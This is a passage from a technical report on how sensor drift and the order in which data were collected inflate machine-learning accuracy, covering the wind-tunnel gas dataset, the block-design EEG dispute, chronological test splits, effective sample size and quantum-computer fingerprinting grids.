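A chronological test can't fix the confounded version. The old period contains only class 0, so a predictor trained on it always outputs class 0, which is always right in the old period and always wrong in the new one. The loss identity still gives a difficulty change of 0 and a mismatch cost of 100 points, but we can't learn anything about the instrument from these numbers. The same problem occurs with ten classes in ten separate batches, because wherever the evaluator splits the data, the later part contains classes that are missing from the training data.

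Partial confounding inflates the score less, and an evaluator can correct for it. Suppose 80% of class 0 comes from the first period and 80% of class 1 from the second. The pooled score is then $0.8 \times 84.1 + 0.2 \times 15.9$, or 70.5%. Discarding readings until each period has equal numbers of both classes brings the score back to 50%, but removes 60% of the data. Balancing is impossible under full confounding because each period contains only one class.

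Drift can give away the answer even when it isn't visible in any one channel. If the offset moves by only half the noise spread, a single sensor gives 59.9% accuracy. Averaging sixteen such sensors with independent noise cuts the noise spread to a quarter, and accuracy is again 84.1%.

### Ten gases in a wind tunnel

A popular gas-sensor dataset has almost exactly this structure. Over 16 months, Vergara and colleagues recorded ten gases in a wind tunnel with 72 metal-oxide sensors, whose electrical resistance changes when they react with a gas. This dataset is different from the 36-month gas dataset that researchers use to test drift correction. Each of the 18,000 recordings lasts 260 seconds, with gas flowing from second 20 to second 200. The published description includes the phrase "a random order", which a reader could take to mean that the gases were also presented in random order.

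For *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Dennler, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) took the collection times from the file names and plotted them by gas. The gases were recorded in batches, often several weeks apart, and never alternated from one recording to the next. The sensors' resting values jumped between batches and drifted within some of them.

To find out how much this mattered, Dennler and colleagues cut the recordings into 0.1-second windows and trained a separate linear classifier on each window, using seven sensors at one position in the tunnel and a random 80/20 split. The classifier for the first window identified the right gas in 94.3% of recordings, even though the gas wasn't released for another 20 seconds.

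This is a negative control, a rerun of the analysis on data that cannot contain the effect, where a sound method should score no better than chance. A pre-exposure baseline makes a particularly good one because it comes from the same sensors on the same day, goes through the same classifier and split, and lacks only the gas. With ten gases, chance is about 10%, but the classifier scored 94.3% on the baseline alone. Whatever it picked up there could account for nearly all of the 100% it reached once gas was flowing over the sensors.

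Subtracting each recording's starting value would fix the problem in example C, because the offset is constant within a period. It fails if the offset also changes during a recording, by different amounts in different periods. For example, the offset might rise by 1 during each class 1 recording and stay constant during each class 0 recording. After subtraction, the averages are 0 for class 0 and 1 for class 1, the noise spread is $\sqrt{2}$ because the starting value is noisy too, and accuracy is $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt{2})$, or 63.8%, even though there is no signal.

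In the wind-tunnel data, accuracy in the first window was at chance after subtraction, because subtraction had set that window to zero. Accuracy was clearly above chance by second 5 and around 80% by second 35. Dennler and colleagues think the gas reached these sensors between seconds 30 and 40, so some of that 80% might be real detection. Only the above-chance scores from before second 20 are indisputable evidence that the order of collection gives away the answer.

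They then looked for a part of the data less affected by drift. They kept three gases recorded close together in time (methanol, ethylene and butanol), dropped the sensor that drifted most, and used recordings from a calmer position in the tunnel. Without subtraction, accuracy was about 75% before the gas was released and hardly changed afterwards, so even here the classifier was relying mostly on when the recordings were made. With subtraction, accuracy stayed just above the chance level of 33.3% until the release, then rose to slightly over 60%.

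A working gas detector should produce a curve like that last one. But the drop from 100% to 60% doesn't measure the inflation, because the calmer position was to the side of the gas stream, where the sensors probably received less gas, and dropping a sensor also removed information. Nobody can work out the true accuracy for all ten gases from these recordings.

Dennler and colleagues list 17 publications that had used the dataset to benchmark gas classification. They worry that researchers may have abandoned good methods because their results on cleaner data couldn't match the scores in those publications. They consider studies of distance to the gas source safe, because those rely on rapid fluctuations rather than the identity of the gas. That seems likely, but the experimenters also varied distance in sequence rather than at random, so the baseline check is worth running there too.

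### One block per class in brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures scalp voltages, which drift over seconds and minutes as electrodes settle, skin potentials change and the person's alertness varies. In 2017 Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could classify EEG recordings by which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, with 82.9% accuracy against a chance level of 2.5%. Many later papers used the same recordings.

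The experiment had a block design. Each of six people saw 50 pictures of one class in a row, for half a second each, then a blank screen for ten seconds, then 50 pictures of the next class. Each person saw only one block per class. The split put 80% of the pictures into training and 10% into testing, so every test example came from the same 25 seconds as dozens of training examples with the same label.

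Li, Johansen and colleagues argued in *Training on the test set?* (2018) that the network had learned to recognise the block and not the object. On the original data, a single millisecond of signal from a random moment while the picture was on screen was enough for 92.9% accuracy. This is hard to explain as object recognition, because a response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds. They also repeated the experiment with a new volunteer, showing the same pictures both in blocks and in random order (a "rapid-event" design). Every classifier they tried was at chance when the order was random.

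In their most telling experiment, the block-label test, Li and colleagues took the random-order recordings, in which each block mixed classes, and gave all 50 pictures in a block the same arbitrary label, so the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. With slow changes (everything below 14 cycles per second) filtered out, their best classifier, a small convolutional network, still identified the right block 47.7% of the time. Without the filter, a linear classifier scored 100%.

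Anyone can run this test on recordings with several sessions or blocks. It measures how well a predictor would do if all it learned was when each example was recorded, and it keeps the real instrument, noise and split.

Li and colleagues also retested the original data by training on five people and testing on the sixth, and accuracy fell to chance. But a genuine effect might also fail to transfer, because brains and electrode positions differ between people, so the journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, adds repeat recordings of the same person. When both runs showed the classes in the same order, a classifier trained on one run and tested on the other did much worse than one trained and tested within a run, though often better than chance on unfiltered data. When the order changed, accuracy fell to chance.

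From this, Li and colleagues derive two conditions, either of which is enough to contaminate a block-design experiment. The first is that test examples come from the same block as training examples of their class, or are close to them in time. The second is that the training and test runs present the classes in the same order. This second condition is easy to miss because it can hold even when the test set is an entire held-out session. If class 7 always comes ten minutes after the start, the predictor can learn what the signal looks like after ten minutes.

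### Ten points or fifty

Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020). They conceded that they had used unfiltered data by mistake and that slow drift had inflated the original 83% accuracy. With proper filtering, their best network, EEG-ChannelNet, reached about 50%. They maintained that this accuracy was real, and that the block-label test inflated accuracy by less than 10 percentage points in their tests, compared with about 50 in Li's.

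They had two pieces of evidence. First, they used the blank screens between blocks as a negative control. Each blank screen falls between two classes in time, so a network that recognised only the time should label it as one of those two classes. The networks did so in 3.8 to 9.1% of cases, where chance is 5%. Second, they ran a random-order experiment with six people, in which block labels gave at most 11.4% accuracy, about 9 points above chance.

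The blank-screen result does not rule out that the network relied on drift during the blocks. A brain watching a black screen produces a different signal from one watching a stream of pictures, so the network might fail on the blanks for that reason. The blanks also lie outside the blocks, whereas the original test examples lay between training examples. A negative control should match the real test in everything except the effect being tested, and the block-label test comes closer to that.

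The figure of under 10 points also depends on the filter. With the filter Li's team used, and data pooled across people as Palazzo's team recommends, their own block-label scores reached 15.8%, which is 13 points above chance.

Palazzo and colleagues attribute the gap between 10 and 50 to how the recordings were made. The original experiment used sessions of about four minutes with rests between them, while Li's recordings ran for over 23 minutes with no reported break. They argue that tired people stop attending to the pictures, so little remains in the signal except drift. They support this with a table in which the inflation rises with duration, from 4 points at four minutes to 17 at eleven and 50 at 23. But the four-minute figure comes from the blank-screen test and the others from block labels, and the longest recordings come from a different laboratory, so the table doesn't isolate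 the effect of duration.

A later comment by Li's group, *Confounds in the Data*, allows a better comparison. In it, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues ran EEG-ChannelNet on the recordings from Li's six volunteers. Palazzo's team had run Li's convolutional network on its own recordings. The table compares the results, all with the same filter and averaged over people. Chance accuracy is 2.5%.

| Recordings | Classifier | Block design, true classes | Random order, block labels |
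|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Convolutional network | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| Li and colleagues | EEG-ChannelNet | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Palazzo and colleagues | Convolutional network | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Palazzo and colleagues | EEG-ChannelNet | 22.0% | 8.9% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of classifier. EEG-ChannelNet gives low block-label scores on both laboratories' recordings, with slightly higher scores on Palazzo's. The convolutional network gives high scores on both, but much higher ones on Li's, so the recordings matter too.

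In Li's recordings the two columns are practically equal, so no accuracy is left to attribute to object recognition. In Palazzo's, the true classes score 13 to 14 points more than the block labels, which is the best evidence for Palazzo's side. But the comparison is confounded because the two columns come from different experiments. The random-order recordings had half as many pictures per person, so there was less training data. They also had 1,000 pictures in 20 blocks of 50, yet the stated chance level implies 40 labels. If two labels shared each block, they would have been harder to tell apart than labels in separate blocks.

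Palazzo and colleagues also argue that pooling data from several people suppresses the bias, since each person drifts differently. Their own experiment with deliberately contaminated data suggests otherwise. Pooling cut the convolutional network's score on the block design from 66.8% to 8.7%, but it raised EEG-ChannelNet's from 80.3% to 91.6%. They also cite work in which EEG identified individuals with 95 to 100% accuracy, and a network that can recognise each person can learn each person's drift separately.

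Defenders of the block design have a stronger point about the random-order design. It shows a new picture every half second with no gap, so the response to one picture runs into the next, and a score at chance could mean that the design blurred a real signal. Block designs usually give a better signal-to-noise ratio. Li's team addressed this objection by keeping the blocks and changing only their order between runs, with one volunteer. On the filtered recordings, every classifier scored at chance, including EEG-ChannelNet. Long recordings of one person are weak support for a general claim, but no defender of the block design has reported a score that holds up when the block order changes.

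### What later experiments found

In 2021 the same group published a much larger experiment, *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*. One man looked at 40,000 pictures, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, in ten sessions over about half a year. Each picture was shown for two seconds, followed by a one-second gap, which avoids the overlap between responses. Each run lasted 20 minutes, far longer than Palazzo's team considers wise, but the average response to a picture was clearly visible in all 100 runs, so he was evidently watching.

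The best classifier reached 7.0%, against a chance level of 2.5%. EEG-ChannelNet scored 2.5%. A single EEG response therefore contains some information about object class, but current methods could extract very little, even with twenty times as much data per person as the original experiment. Ahmed and colleagues sum up the flaw in earlier work by saying that the EEG signal "encodes a clock". They still split the trials at random across sessions, so the 7.0% doesn't estimate accuracy in a later session. Randomising the order stops drift from identifying the class, but drift can still make a predictor go out of date.

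Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023), in *Still an Ineffective Method With supertrials/ERPs*, repeated a disputed comparison between classifiers on a large new dataset that lacks the confound. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) extends the criticism to other tasks, including recognising emotions and detecting which direction a listener is attending to. In these tasks, too, a classifier can score highly by linking labels to slow changes in the signal.

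Such problems also occur outside EEG. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traced the origins of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, which researchers routinely use to compare methods for classifying time series. In 13 of them, the label is an attribute of the recording, such as the season or the weekday. ECGFiveDays asks a classifier to identify which of two dates, five days apart, a heart recording was made on. All the recordings come from one person, so a high score means only that something differed between the two days. In GunPointOldVersusYoung, the label is the recording session, 2003 or 2018, so a classifier could use any change in equipment over those 15 years instead of the actors' age.

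A less obvious case is SemgHandSubjectCh2, where the task is to identify which of five people produced a muscle signal. Each person had one recording session, and the repetitions from it were randomly split between training and testing. A classifier could therefore succeed by recognising how the electrodes were positioned that day. Only testing it on a second session with the same people could show whether it recognises the person.

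Swelam and colleagues found that the test set was not independent of the training set in 41 of the 128 datasets. In 17 of these, some test series are exact copies of training series. The copies affect accuracy more in some datasets than in others. In Crop, a standard classifier got 99.2% of the copies right and 72.2% of the rest. In PowerCons, where over a third of the test series are copies, accuracy on the rest was still 99.1%. Another 65 datasets had too little information to check whether training and test examples came from separate sources, so the true number affected is probably higher than 41.

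### Collecting data in a safer order

Randomising the order of collection is the most reliable remedy, but the method matters. If the offset rises steadily from 0 to 2 over 200 recordings, half of them of each class, recording all of class 0 first makes the class averages differ by 1. A fully random order typically leaves a difference of about 0.08 in either direction. Shuffling within consecutive pairs, so that each pair contains both classes, cuts this to about 0.001. Strict alternation leaves only 0.01, but it makes each class predictable from the one before, so a predictor could use traces of the previous gas in the sensor to infer the current class.

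The 40,000-picture experiment used the same idea on a larger scale. Ahmed and colleagues divided the pictures into 100 sets, each with exactly ten pictures of every class, and shuffled each set. This balanced every run and every session, so an evaluator can analyse any subset of runs and still know the chance level. Other conditions that the experimenter varies, such as wind speed or sensor temperature, need to be balanced and shuffled in the same way.

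When switching between classes is too slow or expensive for this, Dennler and colleagues suggest recording several batches of each class at different times and holding out entire batches for testing. The batches should come in a different order each time, for the reason the EEG experiments showed. They also recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals to record the drift independently of the classes.

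Publishing the exact time of each recording takes almost no effort. Dennler and colleagues could find the problem in the wind-tunnel dataset only because Vergara's team had published the raw signals, including the 20 seconds before each gas release, with the recording times in the file names. Many gas datasets contain only summary features, which would have hidden the problem. Temperature and humidity are also worth publishing, since either can cause the drift.

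For existing data, the evaluator can find out whether the readings reveal their date by training a predictor to name the session instead of the class:

1. Choose readings that can't contain the class, such as baselines, blanks or reference samples. If there are none, use the readings of a single class that appears in several sessions.
2. Split them at random within each session. A random split is right here, because the aim is to see whether the readings carry any trace of the session at all.
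3. Train the kind of predictor under evaluation, and a few others, to name the session, and compare their accuracy with chance.
4. Set the result beside the table of sessions against classes.

Drift can give away the label only if the readings reveal the session *and* the session is informative about the class. The 40,000-picture recordings may well reveal their session, but every session has the same mix of classes, so knowing it doesn't help. In example C, every class 0 reading is early and every class 1 reading is late, so predicting the session is the same task as predicting the class. Step 1 therefore has no usable data unless the laboratory also kept baselines.

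A score near chance in step 3 is weak evidence if the predictors that produced it are weak. On Li's filtered recordings, EEG-ChannelNet barely distinguished the blocks, with 6.5% accuracy, while the convolutional network reached 53.3% on the same signals. An evaluator who had tried only EEG-ChannelNet would have concluded that filtering had removed nearly all information about when the signals were recorded.

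## Placing the cut and measuring how accuracy changes with elapsed time

A chronological test needs a cut date to separate training data from test data. The date alone does not keep later information out of training, because information can still cross the cut through shared sessions, overlapping windows, scaling and tuning. This procedure closes those routes:

1. Fix a rule for the cut date before scoring any predictor.
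2. Move the cut to the nearest boundary between sessions, so that no session has readings on both sides.
3. Split the raw recordings at the cut, and only then divide each side into windows. Leave a gap if readings or labels near the cut depend on each other.
4. Make a second cut inside the training period, and use the part after it to choose settings.
5. Compute scaling, feature selection and decision thresholds from the training period alone.
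6. Retrain with the chosen settings on the whole training period, and score the test period once.

*ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 reviews and comparisons of security datasets for industrial control systems and found that fewer than half applied disciplined partitioning of training and test data.

A simple rule can set the cut date. *INTENT* (2026), a benchmark built on records of user behaviour, puts about 80% of the rows into training and accepts anything from 75% to 85%. It uses a shared rule because no single calendar date left data on both sides for all five of its datasets. Applying the same rule again inside the training period gives the second cut.

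### How information crosses the cut

If the cut between training and test data falls in the middle of a session, the predictor can learn the offset in the test readings. In example A, where the offset rises by 1, if 10% of the training readings come from the same session as the test readings, a threshold midway between the class averages moves from 1 to 1.1 and accuracy rises from 73.9% to 75.6%. A neural network that can identify readings from the new session could gain more.

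Training and test dates can overlap even when each patient's records are all kept on one side of the split. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of clinical forecasting, describes a design with this problem, in which the training data ran until January 2022 and the test data began in December 2020. The corrected version drops every patient whose records fall on both sides of a cut.

A cut date doesn't separate instruments, since the same instrument can have rows before and after it. In *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026), a cut at the 80th percentile of time left 95% of drives with rows on both sides. That is fine if the predictor will keep being used on the same instruments, but if it will be used on new ones, the evaluator has to hold out instruments as well as dates.

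Many predictors take a window of consecutive samples as one example. If windows are $L$ samples long and start $s$ samples apart, neighbours share a fraction $(L-s)/L$ of their samples. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) uses $L = 700$ and $s = 1$, so neighbours share 99.86% of their samples, and a random split puts a near-copy of most test windows into the training set. Raising $s$ from 2 to 100 lowered the random-split score (precision averaged over classes) by a median of 0.256, although some of the drop came from having fewer training windows.

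With a single cut between training and test data, only the windows that span the cut can cause leakage, and they may be a tiny share of the test data. More cuts, as in cross-validation on blocks of time, create more of these windows. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) avoids the problem by dividing the raw signal into chunks and then extracting windows within each chunk, so no window spans a boundary.

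If noise changes slowly, training and test windows can be similar even when they share no samples. For a network of environmental sensors, *Neural Conjugate Aggregation* (2026) measured how long the model's errors stayed correlated and set the gap between training and test data to 36 hours, the shortest delay at which the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. The study drew training and test weeks from all over the year, which this report calls a mixed test, but the same method can set the gap around a single cut. A predictor in real use would also benefit from this correlation, but only for its first 36 hours.

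The gap also has to cover any delay built into the labels. If the label is "a leak within the next seven days", the labels for the last week before the cut depend on what happens after the cut.

Evaluators often scale the readings before training by subtracting their average and dividing by their spread. Scaling all the data at once doesn't change the predictions of a single-threshold rule, because old and new readings are shifted and rescaled by the same amounts, but it can affect other predictors. *ST-GAT* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, cites experiments by Bouke and Abdullah in which preprocessing the data before splitting it raised the accuracy of six classifiers by different amounts.

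Scaling each period by its own average does much more harm. In example A it removes the change in offset entirely, so old-to-new accuracy is 84.1% instead of 73.9%. Choosing the threshold on the test data has the same effect, and either mistake hides the entire loss of accuracy from the mismatch. Subtracting the current average may be a good correction for drift, but then the evaluator is testing the predictor plus the correction, and should compute the average only from readings that would be available when the prediction is made.

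Near-copies also cause problems when settings are chosen by shuffled cross-validation inside the training period. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (Mahmood, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing the penalty in ridge regression, a linear method in which the penalty keeps the coefficients small. The task was to predict people's behaviour from sensors in their homes. Leaving out one training row at a time chose penalties of 0.68 to 1.60, while scoring on separate validation rows chose 62 to 127. A row left out on its own has almost identical neighbours still in the training data, so overfitting does not raise the measured error. On untouched test data, the larger penalties gave lower squared error in all eight comparisons, by 3.7 to 25.1%.

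It makes sense to validate on the latest part of the training period, because the predictor is then tuned by training on older data and predicting newer data, as it will in the test. This keeps the newest data out of training, so the procedure ends with retraining. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a study of air-pollution forecasts, includes a static split that never trains on the last quarter of the history before the test, so its model is already out of date when the test begins, compared with one retrained every month.

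### What a wider gap did to a decay curve

Leaving a gap between the training and test periods has a drawback, since it makes the predictor older when it is tested. With a four-week gap, even the first test example comes four weeks after the newest training data. *Ruby* (2026), which predicts the potency of drug candidates, reports scoring each model on compounds measured 28 to 35 days after its training data end. The evaluator should count elapsed time from the last training example, not from the start of the test period.

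The gap can also change which examples get tested. Mahmood's team tested how quickly a record of someone's behaviour becomes less useful for prediction. They measured how much 20 days of sensor history improved a prediction of the person's next five days, compared with knowing only the person's usual behaviour, and then moved the 20 days further into the past. They ran the test with a buffer of 8 five-day windows between the training and test periods, and again with a buffer of 24. The improvement is in nats, a unit of information, per predicted quantity.

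| Distance of the history | 8-window buffer | 24-window buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | +0.285 | +0.117 |
| 10 days | +0.235 | +0.082 |
| 20 days | +0.173 | +0.006 |
| 30 days | +0.126 | −0.033 |
| 40 days | +0.112 | −0.050 |

With the wider buffer, history more than about 20 days old seems to make predictions worse, but with the narrower one it still helps at 40 days. Yet the decline from 5 to 40 days is almost the same for both buffers (0.173 and 0.167). Mahmood and colleagues attribute the difference in level to which prediction dates remained eligible under each buffer.

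Older history helps less whichever buffer is chosen, but the day on which it appears to stop helping depends on the buffer. An evaluator who wants to compare gaps or distances should score only the examples that are eligible under all of them.

### One cut date gives one draw

The score from a chronological split depends on how the instrument behaved before and after the cut. If the instrument restarted the day after the cut, the test measures the offset from that restart. A different cut might have put the restart in the training period or tested a quieter month. A single cut therefore gives one draw from a distribution of scores, which is not enough to estimate how wide that distribution is.

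A rolling-origin test repeats the chronological test with successively later cut dates. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) trained a model at every date when someone could have deployed it and tested each model on all later dates. They trained on either the whole history or a sliding window of the last four periods. To separate the value of recent data from the value of more data, they also trained on a random sample of the whole history that was the same size as the window. Training on the whole history worked best on many of their medical datasets, while recent data had the advantage on others.

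*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the cut date can matter. The researchers trained a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) to tell five kinds of attack on power grids from normal operation. Each of the 1,529 examples summarises half a second of electrical measurements and network traffic. The scores are macro-F1, which is F1 averaged over the classes with equal weight.

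| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled five-fold cross-validation | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| Five-fold cross-validation on unbroken blocks of time | 0.93 ± 0.06 |
| Rolling-origin, eight cuts | 0.88 ± 0.06 (range 0.77–0.97) |
| One cut: first 75% for training, last 25% for testing | 0.80 |

Keeping blocks of time intact removed most of the near-copies and lowered the score by only 0.03. The single cut lowered it by another 0.13, and Hoque's team concluded that change over time matters more here than leakage. But they could not have known from that cut alone that its placement was unlucky. In the rolling-origin test, they placed cuts at every 5% of the timeline from 50% to 85%, trained on everything earlier and tested on the next 15%. One of the eight scores was 0.97, higher than the shuffled average. An evaluator who chose the cut date after seeing such results could report almost any conclusion,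 which is why the rule for placing the cut needs to be fixed in advance.

The ± 0.06 is the spread of the eight scores, not the uncertainty of their average. Dividing it by $\sqrt{8}$ would give about 0.02, but that assumes the eight tests are independent. Each test block shares two thirds of its span with the next, and the half of the timeline they cover fits only three non-overlapping blocks. *Ruby* avoids this overlap by using separate seven-day test windows and counting each compound once.

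Scores generally fell at later cuts, even though later models had more training data. Hoque and colleagues call this direct evidence of drift, but without a new-to-new control, it could equally mean that the later examples were harder to classify. Four types of model other than random forests also lost 0.05 to 0.12 between the shuffled and rolling-origin tests. The largest loss, from 0.99 to 0.87, was in a network that also takes the four preceding windows as input, and so could benefit most from near-copies.

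Two features of the data limit how far these results apply to other instruments. Each class had its own recording, so the evaluators had to cut every recording at the same fraction of its length, and the model could still identify the recording instead of the attack. Hoque's team therefore treат all the scores as upper bounds. The recordings are also short, with less than three minutes of usable data per class, so the later data come only a minute or two after the earlier data.

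### How many independent tests the data contain

A test block in the smart-grid study has about 230 examples. If errors were independent and 88% of answers were right, chance alone would make scores vary by about 2 points from block to block. The actual spread was 6 points, though this comparison is rough because macro-F1 isn't quite the same as accuracy. Some of the extra spread may be a real trend, but errors that come in runs would also produce extra spread.

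Sessions cause errors to cluster in this way. If a session starts with a bad offset, the predictor makes more mistakes throughout it. For $n$ readings divided into sessions of $m$ readings each, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two readings from the same session. It is the number of independent readings that would give an equally precise score.

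Even a very small $\rho$ matters when sessions are long. If the threshold is 1, as in example A, and the offset after each restart is equally likely to be 0 or 1, accuracy is 84.1% in half of the sessions and 73.9% in the others, and $\rho$ is only 0.016.

| 10,000 test readings, collected as | Effective sample size | Standard error of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session | 63 | 5.2 points |
| 10 sessions of 1,000 | 592 | 1.7 points |
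| 100 sessions of 100 | 3,885 | 0.7 points |
| Fully independent readings | 10,000 | 0.4 points |

Recording for longer within a session hardly helps. Even with unlimited readings per session, ten sessions would be equivalent to only about 630 independent readings. If the test period contains only one session, the evaluator can't estimate $\rho$, because there is no second session to compare it with.

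Overlapping windows inflate the count further. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (2026) points out that, for wearable motion sensors, 75% overlap yields about four times as many test rows per recording as no overlap, but not four times as much evidence. The right unit to count is the recording if the claim is about accuracy on future recordings of the same people, and the person if it is about accuracy on new people.

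Evaluators usually get a valid interval by resampling whole units. They draw sessions at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, compute the score, and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. Mahmood's team did this with participants and households. They also resampled the training runs, because a network's results vary slightly with its random starting point. Leaving out the variation between training runs would have narrowed their intervals by about a fifth. In one comparison, it would have made an unclear result (−0.0031 to +0.0128) look positive (+0.0004 to +0.0075).

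### Estimating current accuracy from recent and older tests

Suppose the evaluator labels a few readings every week and wants to know how accurate a fixed predictor is now. The latest week is the most relevant but gives an imprecise estimate. Averaging over many weeks makes the estimate more precise but includes weeks when the instrument behaved differently.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, let the data set the length of the average. Let $\hat\mu_k$ be the average error over the last $k$ weeks, $\hat v_k$ the standard deviation of the individual errors in that window, and $B_k$ the number of labelled readings. The random uncertainty is roughly

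$$u_k = \hat v_k \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{B_k}}$$

where $\delta$ is a small number that sets how cautious the method is. (The full formula adds a term that shrinks faster as $B_k$ grows.) The bias from using old weeks is unknown, but a long window that disagrees with a shorter, more recent one by more than chance allows is probably biased. The method therefore estimates the bias as

$$b_k = \max_{i \le k}\,\bigl(|\hat\mu_k - \hat\mu_i| - u_k - u_i\bigr)_+$$

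where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. It then picks the $k$ with the smallest $b_k + u_k$.

For example, suppose the evaluator labels 1,000 readings a week for twelve weeks. The offset rises by 1 after week eight, as in example A, so the error rate goes from 15.9% to 26.1%. Averaging all twelve weeks gives 19.3%, far below the current rate. With $\delta = 0.1$ and without the extra term, as in the experiments by Han's team, the method selects the last five weeks and gives 24.1% if each week's error is exactly its expected value. It wrongly includes week eight because that week changes the average by less than the method can distinguish from chance.

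Han's team proved that, with high probability, the estimate's error is within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee available to someone who knew the drift pattern in advance. If the expected error changes by at most $\Delta$ per period and each period supplies one example, the best window is about $\Delta^{-2/3}$ periods long and gives an estimation error of about $\Delta^{1/3}$. Drift that is eight times slower therefore allows a window four times as long and halves the estimation error.

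Their experiments used a version that chooses between models. On apartment prices in Dubai, which changed abruptly, its mean squared error was 0.071, compared with 0.069 for the best fixed window and 0.095 for the longest. On the share of machine-learning papers about deep learning, which changed slowly, its error was 0.0024, compared with 0.0017 for the best fixed window and 0.0067 for using only the latest week. The best fixed window did slightly better both times, but it was a different window for each dataset, and nobody would have known beforehand which to choose.

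Two of the method's assumptions cause problems with instrument data. The method treats readings within a period as independent, so $u_k$ comes out too small when sessions are long. It then treats ordinary differences between sessions as drift and picks too short a window. Entering each session's error rate as one observation avoids this, if there are enough sessions. The method also assumes that the window runs back from the present without a break, so if drift is seasonal, it can't use data from the same month last year without including the months between. Han and colleagues list seasonal patterns as future work.

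### A grid of training and test windows

A rolling-origin test gives one series of scores. Training a separate predictor on each period and testing it on every period gives a full grid, with training periods as rows and test periods as columns. The diagonal holds the control tests. Cells to the right of the diagonal are chronological tests, and cells to the left test predictors on data from before their training period. Nobody could use a predictor that way in practice, but these scores help to show what changed.

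*Drift Happens* scores models on all of a future period's data but on only the held-out share of periods they trained on, so the test examples within a column are not quite the same. Using all the data makes the future scores more precise, but using the held-out share for every period is better for calculating the mismatch cost.

Martina and colleagues, in *Learning the noise fingerprint of quantum devices*, published such a grid for two IBM quantum computers, Belem and Quito. They ran the same four-qubit circuit on both and measured two of the qubits at nine points in the circuit. Two perfect machines would produce the same outcome frequencies, so any consistent difference between Belem and Quito comes from the hardware and its noise. A support vector machine, which separates classes with the widest possible margin, learned to identify the machine from these frequencies.

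The data were divided into ten consecutive windows, each with 200 runs per machine. Most windows lasted about 12 hours, and the whole experiment took up to a week. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the ten training windows.

| Trained on | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 92.5 | 88.0 | 86.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
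| Window 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Window 5 | 98.0 | 93.5 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Window 6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Window 9 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Window 10 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The predictor trained on window 1 fell to 86.5% accuracy on window 6 but was back at 100% by window 8. This surprised Martina's team, who suggest that the cause was either the machines' periodic calibration or delays in IBM's job queue, which spread the later runs unevenly over time. They add that accuracy does fall with time within the first 1,000 runs per machine. That is true of the top row, but the predictor trained on window 5 did better on window 1 than on window 2, which is closer in time.

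The rest of the grid suggests that the noise had not returned to its earlier state by window 9. If it had, a predictor trained on window 9 would have done as badly on window 6 as the one trained on window 1, which scored 86.5%. Instead, the predictor trained on window 9 scored 96.0%. In a separate experiment, a classifier that used all nine measurement points could tell Belem's first window from each of windows 3 to 10 with 100% accuracy, so Belem at least had not gone back to its old state.

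A simpler explanation is that windows 8 to 10 were easy. All ten predictors scored 100% on them, whatever their training window. The noise had changed, but the two machines still fell on the right sides of every predictor's boundary. This is visible only in the columns, so someone who had just the top row would see a recovery and might credit it to the old training data.

In the grid, all the chronological scores below 98% come from training on windows 1 to 3 and testing on windows 4 to 6. Something seems to have changed around window 4, and a predictor's accuracy depended more on whether its training data came from before or after that change than on the number of hours between training and testing. Identifying the cause would take further tests. Averaging the scores by elapsed time would make the drop look like a slight decline due to ageing. Zhou and colleagues keep the scores separate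 because summary statistics can conceal a shift.

### Why a decay curve is a poor forecast

Accuracy was 100, 100 and 99.5% in the first three windows, so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that the predictor was stable. A straight line fitted to the first six scores predicts about 74% for window 10, but the actual score was 100%.

Other experiments on IBM machines found little decay. Mi, Deng and Szefer (2022), in *Device- and Locality-Specific Fingerprinting of Shared NISQ Quantum Computers*, identified nine machines by their crosstalk, the errors that operations on one qubit cause in its neighbours. They collected nine batches of data over 12 days, with recalibrations in between, and trained a classifier on the first batch alone. In later batches, they saw no significant loss of accuracy for circuits with at least four qubits and a moderate loss for smaller ones. *Quantum Computer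 Fingerprinting using Error Syndromes* (2025) reports no apparent decline over four days that included several recalibrations.

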